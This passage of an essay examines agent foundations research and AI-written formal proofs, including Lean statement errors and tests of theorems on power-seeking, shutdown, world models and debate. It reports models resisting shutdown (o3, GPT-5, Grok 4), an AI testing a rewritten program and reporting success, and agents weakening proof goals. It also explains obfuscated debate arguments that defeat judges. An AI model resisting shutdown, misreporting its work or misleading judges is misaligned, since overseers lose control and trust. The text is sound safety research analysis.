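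It is less clear how much they still needed it by August 2026. In *The Plan*, written around the end of 2025, Wentworth still called natural latents a major foothold but said his main focus had moved elsewhere. The conjecture was open again by then. Either it had been less of a bottleneck than he and Lorell thought, or they had found enough work that didn't depend on it.

So far, the proof doesn't seem to have changed what people do with trained systems. Nobody who worked on it has reported using it to find or translate a concept in a neural network. Wentworth and Lorell described a plausible way to start in their August 2025 post. Stochastic latents are relatively easy to find in data, because a researcher only has to look for three variables, each of which explains what the other two have in common. The theorem implies that a deterministic latent also exists, so the researcher can then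 look for it.

But Lorell's first proof didn't show how to find one, and he listed a constructive proof among the things he still wanted. Trying every possibility is feasible only in the smallest cases. If *X* and *Y* have ten possible values each, there are 100 possible pairs, and about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> ways to sort them into just two groups.

Wentworth also lists more basic gaps. Natural latents specify which information a mind should track, but not how it will represent that information or what laws connect one high-level quantity to another. To recognise a concept inside a network, researchers need to know how training stores patterns from the world in it, and he considers that question wide open. He hopes that studying trained networks will help answer it by showing which representations different networks converge on.

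Some of his readers doubted that the theory was heading in the right direction. One thought he had tried to jump from a few simple examples to a general theory, when he should have studied particular words and concepts in detail first. Another thought that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to our understanding of concepts, and that most of the work was still to be done. This reader compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy.

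The more specific objection was that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built. An AI could predict people's behaviour very well without sorting it into the categories people use. The translation theorem would still apply wherever two parts of the world shared a natural latent, as two volumes of gas share a temperature. But nobody has shown that the concepts people would most want an AI to have are natural latents, and a smaller value of *C* would not help show it.

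## What a proof checker does not check: statements and definitions

Lean can guarantee that a statement follows from its definitions, but not that it is the right statement to prove. A second person had independently formalised the natural latents conjecture, which gave some reassurance about its wording, but most theorems don't get this check.

A correct proof can fail to answer the question that matters in three ways. The statement may contain a mistake and mean something its author didn't intend. Somebody may have knowingly swapped in an easier variant. Or the statement may be exactly what its author intended, but the concept in it wasn't worth defining. How long the worry about provable but irrelevant questions lasts depends on whether AI soon gets good at writing statements and definitions as well as proofs.

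### Proving something nobody meant

At the end of November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, a prover built by Harmonic, had solved problem 124 in the database of Erdős problems and written the proof in Lean. The problem was almost thirty years old. Lean users discussed this in the thread Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wanted somebody who knew the Erdős problems to check the statement before everyone got excited.

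The problem starts with several different whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. The fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, must add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether you can make every large enough whole number by adding entries from a list of all the bases' powers, using each entry at most once.

The difficulty depends on whether the list includes 1, which is the zeroth power of every base. If it does, the list for 3, 4 and 7 starts 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and the full proof is short. Brown's criterion, a known result, implies that you can make every whole number if no entry exceeds the total of the smaller entries by more than 1. For any entry *x*, the formula for a geometric series shows that the powers of *d* below *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). The total over all the bases is therefore at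 least *x* − 1, so the list meets the criterion.

Without the 1s, the list starts 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and you can't make 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 or 15. Proving that such gaps eventually stop is much harder. It also requires an extra condition on the bases, since bases that are all multiples of 3 can only make multiples of 3. Erdős and three colleagues asked the harder question in a 1996 paper. The easy version comes from two obscure problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database, speculated in the Lean thread that Erdős might have written the problem down wrongly.

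Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes two mathematicians on how the problem was stated. Boris Alexeev of Harmonic, who ran Aristotle on the problem, believed that the Lean statement matched the one in the database. Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had omitted a hypothesis, and that nobody had noticed how easy this made the problem until Aristotle solved it. Both are right, because the mistake, if it was one, was in Erdős's statement and not in its translation into Lean.

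A prover run on a large collection of problems will mostly solve the ones it finds easy. A mistake in the wording can make a problem easy, so flawed statements can be overrepresented among the solutions even if nobody chose them for being easy. Suppose 30 of 1,000 formal statements contain such a mistake, and a weak prover solves 90% of the flawed statements but only 2% of the correct ones. It then solves 27 flawed statements and about 19 correct ones, so more than half of its solutions answer the wrong question, although only 3% of the statements were wrong. If a stronger prover solves the same 27 flawed statements and half of the correct ones, that share drops to about 5%. This problem should therefore become less common among results as provers improve.

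People can also fix the wording of a problem before an AI tries to prove it. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully resolved by AI working autonomously. The problem is to find numbers *a*, *b* and *n* for which *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, with *a* + *b* somewhat larger than *n*. If nothing limits how much larger, choosing *a* = *n* solves the problem trivially, because the two expressions become identical. People had discussed the wording on the database's forum, and the version that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle proved in January 2026 keeps *a* + *b* within a narrow band above *n*.

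A definition can also be wrong. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) gives the example of an early attempt to formalise quadratic reciprocity, a classic theorem about prime numbers. No number satisfied the attempt's definition of "prime", and the proof succeeded because any claim is true of every member of an empty set. Mathematicians now guard against this by testing definitions on known cases, such as checking that 7 is prime and 8 isn't. DeDeo and Duede point out that such tests add evidence that a definition is right but never prove it.

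Mistakes that make a statement false are easier to catch, because someone will eventually notice that the proof doesn't work. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes AI agents formalising a logic textbook. One agent left out a condition at the very end of a long definition. Later agents kept failing to prove a theorem that needed the condition, and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the problem to the missing condition. Mistakes that made a statement too easy were more dangerous, because the agents could prove it and carry on.

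An AI that writes both the definitions and the proof has more chances to make the task easier, whether or not it is trying to cheat. When engineers asked an early version of Google's Gemini to test a deliberately faulty sorting program, it rewrote the program correctly, tested the new version, and reported success. Lean isn't designed to stop deliberate cheating. Its kernel has no known holes, but a Lean file can run other code while Lean processes it, so cautious users write the main statement themselves and check the AI's files for anything odd.

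Writing the statement by hand works well when its concepts are already in mathlib. An AI prover can't redefine "prime", for example, to make the proof easier. But mathlib has no accepted definition of an agent, so a researcher in agent foundations has to write one as well as the theorem statement.

This may also affect which questions researchers choose. In the thread about problem 124, Joseph Myers described collections of formal conjectures as massively biased toward areas whose definitions already exist in mathlib. Buzzard's example was the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the most famous open problems, which claims that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. At the time, mathlib defined neither quantity. The natural latents conjecture, by contrast, can be stated using finite probability tables and logarithms, which made it much easier to give to a prover than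 a question about a trained system's goals.

### An easier version of a famous problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can blow up, meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents had found a blow-up and that Lean had checked the proof. But in OpenAI's proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

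Everyone knew what the theorem meant, and it answers the question as the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote it. The official description allows a proof that flows always stay smooth to assume there is no outside force, but allows a proof that they can blow up to include one. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole. Many mathematicians cared more about whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

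A force makes the problem easier because you can pick any flow you like and calculate the force that would produce it. But if the flow blows up, the force usually does too. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed to avoid this. They build the flow in stages, adding finer and finer ripples. Each ripple nearly satisfies the equations without any force, so it needs only a tiny additional one. As an illustration, if stage *k* added 1 to the top speed and 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> to the force, the speed would grow without limit while the force never exceeded 1. The force in the actual construction has to shrink much faster than this to stay smooth.

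Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had just extended this method to simpler fluid equations. Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how much OpenAI's proof owes to that work. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force.

Tao (2026) outlines the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. First, a computer finds an approximate flow that keeps repeating itself at smaller scales. For example, if a flow satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations, so does a copy that is half the size, moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. If the first cycle takes one second, the next takes a quarter of a second, then a sixteenth, and so on. Infinitely many cycles fit into 4/3 seconds, and the speed doubles in each. The second part of the proof shows that an exact flow exists close to the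 approximate one. In a much simpler case, 1.414² is less than 2 and 1.415² is more, so 2 must have an exact square root between 1.414 and 1.415.

The main idea of the harder proof therefore doesn't seem to have come from the easier one. In September, Tao (2026) had already called the numerical approach the more mainstream way to look for a blow-up. Buckmaster had given a talk in July on using it to get rigorous proofs, as theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out on Mathstodon. The forced case may still have helped in other ways. Buckmaster wrote in September that his latest work with a force suggested a path to unforced blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. He, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu proved unforced Euler blow-up in November too.

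The two Navier–Stokes results came ten weeks apart, so the easier, forced variant didn't distract people from the harder, unforced case for long. This gives some support to the view that researchers will return to their original questions. But the unforced problem was famous and exactly stated, and nobody could mistake the forced proof for a solution to it. A researcher in agent foundations who proves an easier variant often has no exact statement of the harder question to compare it with.

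### A correct theorem about a rock

Suppose a researcher wants to prove a theorem about which machines will resist being switched off. She sets up ten situations in which a machine can either act or do nothing. In five of them, the machine will shut down unless it acts, and in the other five it will keep running unless it acts.

She defines an agent as anything whose choices always maximise some utility function over situations and actions. Any behaviour fits this definition, because we can give a utility of 1 to the choices a thing makes and 0 to the choices it doesn't. With ten choices of two options each, for example, all 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible patterns of behaviour qualify. Rocks and thermostats therefore count as agents, even though the definition looks reasonable and may be exactly what she meant.

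A prover could derive many correct theorems from this definition, for example that every agent does what it values most. That theorem is true of a language model in the same sense that it is true of the rock, so it gives no reason to expect anything in particular of the model. A careless reader might still conclude that the model, being an agent, has goals and will protect them.

Now suppose she requires the utility to depend only on whether the machine is running afterwards, and the machine to prefer one outcome to the other. That leaves only two of the 1,024 patterns, always staying on and always ending up off. The rock fails because, by doing nothing, it ends up on in five situations and off in five. A language model whose answer depends on the wording of the request also fails. That is a drawback if she wants a theorem about language models, but she has learned something about them.

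Whether a definition should exclude thermostats depends on the question that motivates it, and Lean has no information about that question. Someone studying feedback might want to include thermostats, and a definition in terms of room temperature would do so. Someone worried about an AI that disables its off switch needs a definition that separates such an AI from a thermostat.

The researcher could still use a prover to test her definitions, by asking it to prove that every possible pattern of behaviour counts as an agent. It would succeed at once with her first definition, which she could then throw away. She should probably run a test like this before proving anything else. But passing it would show only that a definition excludes something, and her second definition might exclude all the machines she cares about.

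### Are language models any good at definitions?

Ilin and Nugent (2026) look at this question most closely, in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*. (In Lean, "sorry" marks a gap in a proof.) They had AI agents formalise Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry. The theorem implies that a space's cohomology groups, which are algebraic measurements of the space, are all trivial above its dimension. Ilin and Nugent wrote the Lean statement themselves, using only definitions from mathlib, and gave Anthropic's Claude Code a textbook proof to follow.

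By early April 2026, after nine active days, the agent had a complete proof of about 5,000 lines. Ilin and Nugent found this remarkable and thought it would have been impossible a year earlier. Then one of them, an expert in Lean and mathlib, reviewed the work to see whether other mathematicians might want to build on it.

The agent wrote 62 definitions of its own, and only one was done properly. That one extended a construction from open sets to closed sets, and the agent had probably copied the approach from mathlib's definition for open sets. Most of the others were too specific to the proof or unnecessary. For example, one saved a single character of typing, and another had a long name that referred to three concepts it had nothing to do with.

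The agent also tended to weaken what it was proving. Several times it set out to prove that two quantities were equal, then proved only that if one was zero, so was the other, because that was all the rest of the proof needed. This is a very small example of drift toward a provable variant, and it happened without funding or career incentives.

After the review, Claude and OpenAI's Codex spent about two weeks working through the expert's complaints. They fixed nearly everything that had a clear test for completion, such as confusing file names or a theorem with an unnecessary assumption. But they rarely found other theorems that needed the same fixes, and the definitions were no better the second time. Ilin and Nugent think this is because a good definition has to suit uses that nobody has thought of yet, while the agents were working toward the next proof that Lean would accept.

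This was one project with one reviewer, and the models are now several versions old. The expert was also judging whether definitions would be convenient in a library, not whether they capture a real phenomenon. Still, capturing a real phenomenon seems harder, because for library definitions the models at least have thousands of good examples in mathlib to imitate.

More recent evidence points the same way, though less directly. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's proof projects with mathlib. A good intermediate claim normally shortens a proof, because you prove it once and then reuse it. A 50-line argument that comes up ten times takes 500 lines if you repeat it, but only about 60 if you prove it once and cite it. In OpenAI's projects, 40% of the proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than they would have been without them, compared with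 13% in mathlib. OpenAI's proofs also achieved 31% of the shortening possible through such reuse, compared with 73% for mathlib's. But people have spent years tidying mathlib, so part of the gap may come from editing.

AI can invent useful mathematical objects. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture depended on a construction that specialists hadn't been trying. That construction could be judged by whether it led to a proof of a famous statement, but there is no such test for a proposed definition of an agent.

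Earlier in 2026, the agent foundations researcher John Wentworth found models little help with new ideas, even though his collaborator David Lorell tried to give a model some of their work at least once a day. Models made the pair's programming much faster, but Wentworth considered even Claude Code's taste mediocre and wouldn't let it run their research code unsupervised.

In August, Lorell used language models to prove the natural latents conjecture, which four people had tried and failed to prove. Months earlier, models had almost always been useless for new work. But Wentworth and Lorell had written the conjecture themselves and chosen both definitions in it. I know of no case in which a model has proposed a concept that agent foundations researchers then adopted.

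### If definitions are only a year behind

Geoffrey Irving doesn't expect this gap to last. He told 80,000 Hours that models' softer skills, such as intuition and fuzzy planning, lag behind their skill at tasks a computer can check, but not "by years".

He doesn't think this takes a sudden breakthrough. He believes AI companies already train models on tasks without a checkable answer by having a model judge the results, which works up to a point. Customers try the models on slightly fuzzier tasks, and the companies see where the models fail and buy or generate data to fill the gap. As models get better at AI research, they also get better at turning poor data into good training tasks. Some skills also carry over, since planning a proof has something in common with planning a business project.

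When the interviewer suggested that all this might take ten years, Irving agreed that it could and said he hoped so. He also admitted that his work as a researcher might bias him. He would like to see a graph of how fast models are improving at unverifiable tasks, but doesn't know of one. His forecast is therefore an informed guess, and the evidence on definitions neither confirms nor refutes it. Somebody could make a rough version of his graph, starting at one out of 62, by giving each new model the vanishing theorem and having the same expert count the good definitions.

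AI models might also learn to define agency more slowly than they learn other soft skills. Millions of people do taxes or run companies, and they leave plenty of records for a model to learn from, but only a few people have produced a definition as good as Turing's definition of computation. A company could train models on mathlib reviewers' comments on proposed definitions, but that would mainly teach the models to write good library code.

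If Irving is right, however, the pull toward provable questions should be temporary. It arises because provers speed up proofs but not the rest of the work. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the prover cut the time needed for a result on the provable variant to 80 hours, while a result on the motivating question still took 1,000. The variant was therefore worth choosing even if its result had only 0.08 times the value. If AI then cut the 1,000 hours to 100, the variant's result would again need 80/100 = 0.8 times the value to be worth choosing, as it did before provers existed.

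A short lag could still do harm. Irving thinks superintelligence may arrive within two or three years, so a single year of drift might use up a third to a half of the time left. Poor definitions can also persist after people stop writing them. Ilin and Nugent warn that converting theorems from a bad definition to a good one can be harder than starting again. That may matter less now, since AI agents are good at this sort of well-specified rewriting.

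The harder problem is deciding which definitions to trust. A model that can propose one good definition of an agent can probably propose a hundred plausible ones, and somebody has to choose among them. Resolution plans to leave such choices to its researchers, at least at first. If models become better than people at choosing, researchers will be tempted to let them do it. But agent foundations was meant to tell people what a safe agent is before they had to rely on one. People can use a proof from an AI they don't trust because Lean checks it, but Lean doesn't check whether a definition is the right one, so they would need another reason to trust the definition. The most convincing reason would be a theorem that used it to predict something new about a trained system.

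## Have theorems about idealised agents told us anything about trained systems?

Four well-known results, on power-seeking, shutdown, world models and debate, give some idea of how far theorems about idealised agents have helped people understand trained ones. This section covers them because somebody later tested or publicly reconsidered each one. Most theorems in agent foundations have had neither kind of attention, so these four probably make the field look better than a random sample would.

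### Do most goals favour staying switched on?

AI safety researchers have long suspected that a capable agent would try to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help with nearly any final goal. They call this instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of the idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

In a simple example, an agent at a fork can go left to a state called Off, which it can never leave, or right to a room from which it can settle permanently in state A or state B. The agent cares only about its average reward over the long run, so only the state where it ends up matters. Three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to Off, A and B in six ways.

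| Off | A | B | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |

Going right is best in four of the six cases. If the agent could settle in 99 states on the right instead of two, going right would be best in 99% of cases.

The general proof relies on swapping rewards. Whenever a set of rewards makes Off the best place to end up, swapping the rewards of Off and A makes A the best. Each set of rewards that makes going left best can therefore be paired with one that makes going right best, and some sets that make going right best remain unpaired. Turner and colleagues proved this for finite environments with the right symmetries, including ones where actions have random effects. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while a living player can still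 reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore best under most ways of rewarding the player, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real score.

They also defined power, roughly as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in Off can expect 1/2, while one that can choose between A and B can expect 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

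Applying the theorem to a trained system means assuming that the system acts optimally and that training is about as likely to give it one arrangement of rewards as another. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their results covered only optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They still expected the main conclusions to carry over.

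Richard Ngo objected early on that optimal behaviour was the wrong thing to study. He argued that an optimal policy for an environment like the real world would be an impossibly large cheat sheet, which has little to do with skill. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but he could still predict that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, wasn't going to take over the world. Turner disagreed at the time, but later wrote that Ngo had been right and that not listening to him had been a serious error that made Turner's own work much less useful.

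Turner also came to think he had misunderstood reward. In training, a reward mostly controls how strongly the algorithm adjusts the network after each action. The network may never have reward as a goal, or even represent it. If so, we can't count the goals a network might end up with by counting reward functions. Turner says this mistake led him to misdirect thousands of hours into theorems about power-seeking.

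Counting functions can also mislead. Researchers trained a network on 992 sums of four-digit numbers, and it generalised to new sums. Someone who counted functions would have expected it to fail, because nearly all the functions that fit those 992 examples get most other sums wrong. Training is far more likely to produce some functions than others, and the number of functions of each kind is a poor guide to which ones it will produce.

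In a 2022 sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli conceded that trained agents needn't be even approximately optimal. Their new theorem requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, which means that changing something such as the rewards can redirect it. Suppose the agent at the fork picks two of the three final states at random and heads for the better one. This agent optimises poorly but is still more likely to go right than left in the same four of the six cases. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that turns left whatever the rewards, because that agent isn't retargetable.

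This was an improvement, and Turner thinks the sequel is more likely to apply to real agents. But the sequel still counts arrangements of rewards, and developers don't choose among those at random.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to deal with training directly. They assumed, roughly, that an agent learns some reward function that fits its training, and that all such functions are equally likely. The same swapping argument then makes the agent likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds the assumption implausible. It implies that if an agent has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and then comes across an unattended albino snake, which it has never seen before, it is at least as likely to steal the snake as to walk away. Real models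 do much better because they learn general features of situations, such as what theft is.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan and Tanwisuth, October 2026) is the closest thing to a test. It measured how often saved versions of the language model OLMo-3 showed behaviour such as self-preservation or resistance to oversight. The rate was 25.0% before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, rose to 46.1% about 200 steps into that training, and fell to 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for a larger version of the model, it fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

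This is evidence against the simple idea that training on rewards makes a model steadily more power-seeking, but it is hardly evidence about the theorem, which doesn't predict a percentage or a direction of change during training. Because the theorem is about most reward functions, almost no measurement of a single model could contradict it.

The informal argument may still be right. Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that he thinks it is basically correct, because planning means finding intermediate goals that help with a final one, and companies work hard to train models to plan. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, expects results about instrumental convergence to be more predictive if future agents get the chance to acquire nearly absolute power. No current model has had that chance, so neither view is easy to test.

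### Training an agent not to mind how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley set out conditions under which an agent will interfere with its off switch. Thorstad presents them as six conditions. Four require orderly preferences. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The fifth requires the agent to plan by predicting its own later choices. The sixth requires it to care only about the results of tampering with the switch, not the tampering itself.

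Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the shutdown button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. It values running at 10 and being shut down at 4.

- Prevent the press: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4
- Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.0
- Press the button: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

Thornley proved that any agent that meets the six conditions will prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to keep running, and will press the button itself if it prefers to be shut down. A designer who wants the agent to leave the button alone therefore has to remove its preference between the two outcomes.

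The earlier bonus of *u* − *s* removes the agent's reason to interfere, but the reason returns if running becomes slightly more valuable than the designer expected. Thornley wants a lack of preference that survives small changes like this, as with Ann and Ben's committee, which wouldn't swap A for B or B for A even if A became slightly better. He proposes that an agent should have preferences only between futures of the same length. It would choose the better of two five-step plans, but it would have no preference between any five-step plan and any two-step plan, however good either was.

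Thorstad thinks the theorem leaves out the fact that people usually ask when they want to shut something down. His dog would rather keep something disgusting it has found, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares at all about what people want, or that takes an urgent request as a sign of danger, may prefer to comply when asked. To reach an alarming conclusion, we would also have to assume that the agent hardly cares what people want.

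Tests on language models partly support him. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the instructions asked the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. All these models are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact percentages matter less than how much a clear request reduced resistance.

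Thornley and his collaborators turned the proposal into a training method. Their reward scheme, DReST, rewards an agent for doing well given the length of each game, but gives less reward when the agent keeps choosing the same length. In a simplified version, an agent plays ten games. A perfect game earns 1 point the first time the agent chooses that length, and each repeat of the length multiplies the points by another 0.9. An agent that plays ten perfect long games earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or about 6.5 points. One that plays five perfect long games and five perfect short ones earns about 8.2. The agent therefore learns to mix the lengths while playing each game as well as it can.

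In a small first test, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley and colleagues, 2025) found that simple agents moving around a grid learned to score well on both neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is how evenly the agent spreads its choices across trajectory lengths, measured in bits. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 bit and a 90:10 split scores 0.47. Usefulness is how much the agent collects, as a fraction of the most it could have collected at the length it chose.

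In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) found that their DReST agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness on a test set than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the learning algorithm. They also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and put them in an unfamiliar setting where they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

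| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The second row of Cullen and colleagues' results looks like a solution, but the first doesn't. A model with a 30% chance of interfering on each of ten independent choices has a 97% chance of interfering at least once. Cullen and colleagues call the results early evidence. Still, the training lowered interference in a setting the models hadn't trained in, which probably wouldn't have happened if they had only learned to toss a coin in one game.

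The method also limits how much an agent achieves. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers ten. An agent that always extends the game collects ten coins, while one that extends it half the time averages 5.5, yet both get a perfect score for usefulness. Thorstad calls this a high safety tax, since people often want an agent to keep working so that it can do more good. Cullen and colleagues know about the problem, and whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown.

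Thornley's theorem gave researchers a property to train for, but it didn't predict how any language model would behave. Researchers could train for this property without assuming that models already had tidy preferences. They still have to assume that a model trained to choose lengths at random has lost its preference between them, and would still lack it if much more were at stake.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

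Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take several steps, its behaviour must encode an accurate model of its environment. Anyone who can question the agent can recover that model. Some AI researchers have hoped to build general agents without teaching them how the world works, by rewarding whatever actions succeed, but the theorem implies that an agent trained this way would still have to learn a world model to become general.

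A world model here lists, for every situation and action, the probability of each possible next situation. Suppose we want to know how often a robot's key opens a stiff lock. We tell the robot to try the lock 100 times, but first to predict whether the lock will open more than 50 times. The robot succeeds if its prediction is correct, so a competent robot predicts the likelier result. We then repeat the task with 60, 70 and so on in place of 50. If the robot's prediction switches from yes to no at around 70, the lock opens about 70% of the time. We can therefore estimate the probability without asking the robot for it or looking inside the robot.

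Richens and colleagues' theorem allows the agent to make mistakes. Let *n* be the greatest number of steps in the goals it can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, so that it achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If *P* is the true probability of some event, the recovered estimate is wrong by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an event has a probability of 50%, an agent with a 10% failure rate on goals of up to 51 steps gives an estimate within about 0.105 of the true probability. With goals of up to 5,001 steps, the estimate is within about 0.011. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent can still give an estimate within about 0.105 if it handles goals of up to 451 steps.

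The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If something has a 0.1% chance of happening, the 51-step agent's estimate could be off by nearly 0.7 percentage points, about seven times the true figure. An agent can be competent by this definition and still have poor estimates for unlikely accidents, which are often what people responsible for safety care about most.

Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. The theorem shows only that the information is in an agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses its world model to plan.

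The assumption about competence is demanding, because a single goal at which the agent always fails makes δ equal to 1 and the guarantee useless. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents that violated it. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although every agent failed completely at some goals, the recovered models had a low average error. This error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that meet the assumption.

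This is a good result for theory. The researchers predicted what would happen and how fast, and found it under conditions worse than the theorem allows. But there were only 20 states, and the agents could see exactly which one they were in. A language model that works on someone's email sees only part of its situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem toward such cases. Nobody seems to have used the method to recover a world model from a deployed language model.

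Developers have noticed the theorem, though. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the claim that general agents must learn world models as a reason to train a language model to simulate the environments that agents work in. The theorem supports this only loosely. It implies that a capable agent already has a world model, so it doesn't show that a separate one would help.

The result also improves on the "good regulator" theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. People often cite that theorem as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves much less, because under its definition a controller that always takes the same action can count as a model of the system. Similarly, a rock could count as an agent under the definition in the earlier shutdown example. The older theorem's proof can therefore be correct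 without showing what information a controller has about the system.

### Debate between AI systems

The original guarantee for debate was that a fast judge could in principle use it to settle any problem in PSPACE. A later version with cross-examination extended this to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions would be far too long for anyone to write down. An argument could apparently be as long as necessary if each step made sense to a person.

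Both guarantees assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The hope was that real debaters would be clever enough to find the weak point in an opponent's argument and lead the judge to it. The method also depends on people being able to judge the individual steps.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported what happened when people debated physics problems in front of judges who didn't know the answers. At first, dishonest debaters won by being vague and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. The researchers' fix was to let the opponent cross-examine a copy of the debater who had made the claim, which didn't know what had been said since. They repaired several other weaknesses in the same way, but then found one they couldn't repair.

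A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it that neither side could find. The debater repeatedly adds a claim that sounds reasonable, would support the false answer, and has about a 50% chance of being true. After ten independent claims, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand, so the argument is almost certainly wrong, but the debater who wrote it doesn't know where. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

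If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The problem is worse because honest arguments can be long too. One honest argument that they had only partly written out already had about 30 steps, and the largest disagreement about any final step was between probabilities of 100% and 96%. A judge who gave each of 30 independent steps a 96% chance of being true would give the whole argument only a 29% chance.

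Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that a quick test shows isn't prime. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors, which are extremely hard to find. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different, but they couldn't find a reliable difference between honest and dishonest arguments about the physics problems.

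They concluded that if the debaters have only a reasonable amount of computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. These are roughly the conclusions for which a debater could present a proof short enough for the judge to check with the help of random choices. Most of the original guarantee's appeal depended on the debaters having unlimited computing power.

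Irving told 80,000 Hours that this problem first showed up in experiments and was then easy to describe in theory. Barnes and Christiano give theory a little more credit, saying that Irving and others had warned years earlier that optimal play might be too hard for real debaters. They say the new discovery was how often people could exploit this in ordinary language. So theorists knew where the guarantee might fail, but not that a moderately clever person could regularly make it fail.

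*Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* reported another discouraging result in 2022. People who read short arguments for a right and a wrong answer did no better than people who read none.

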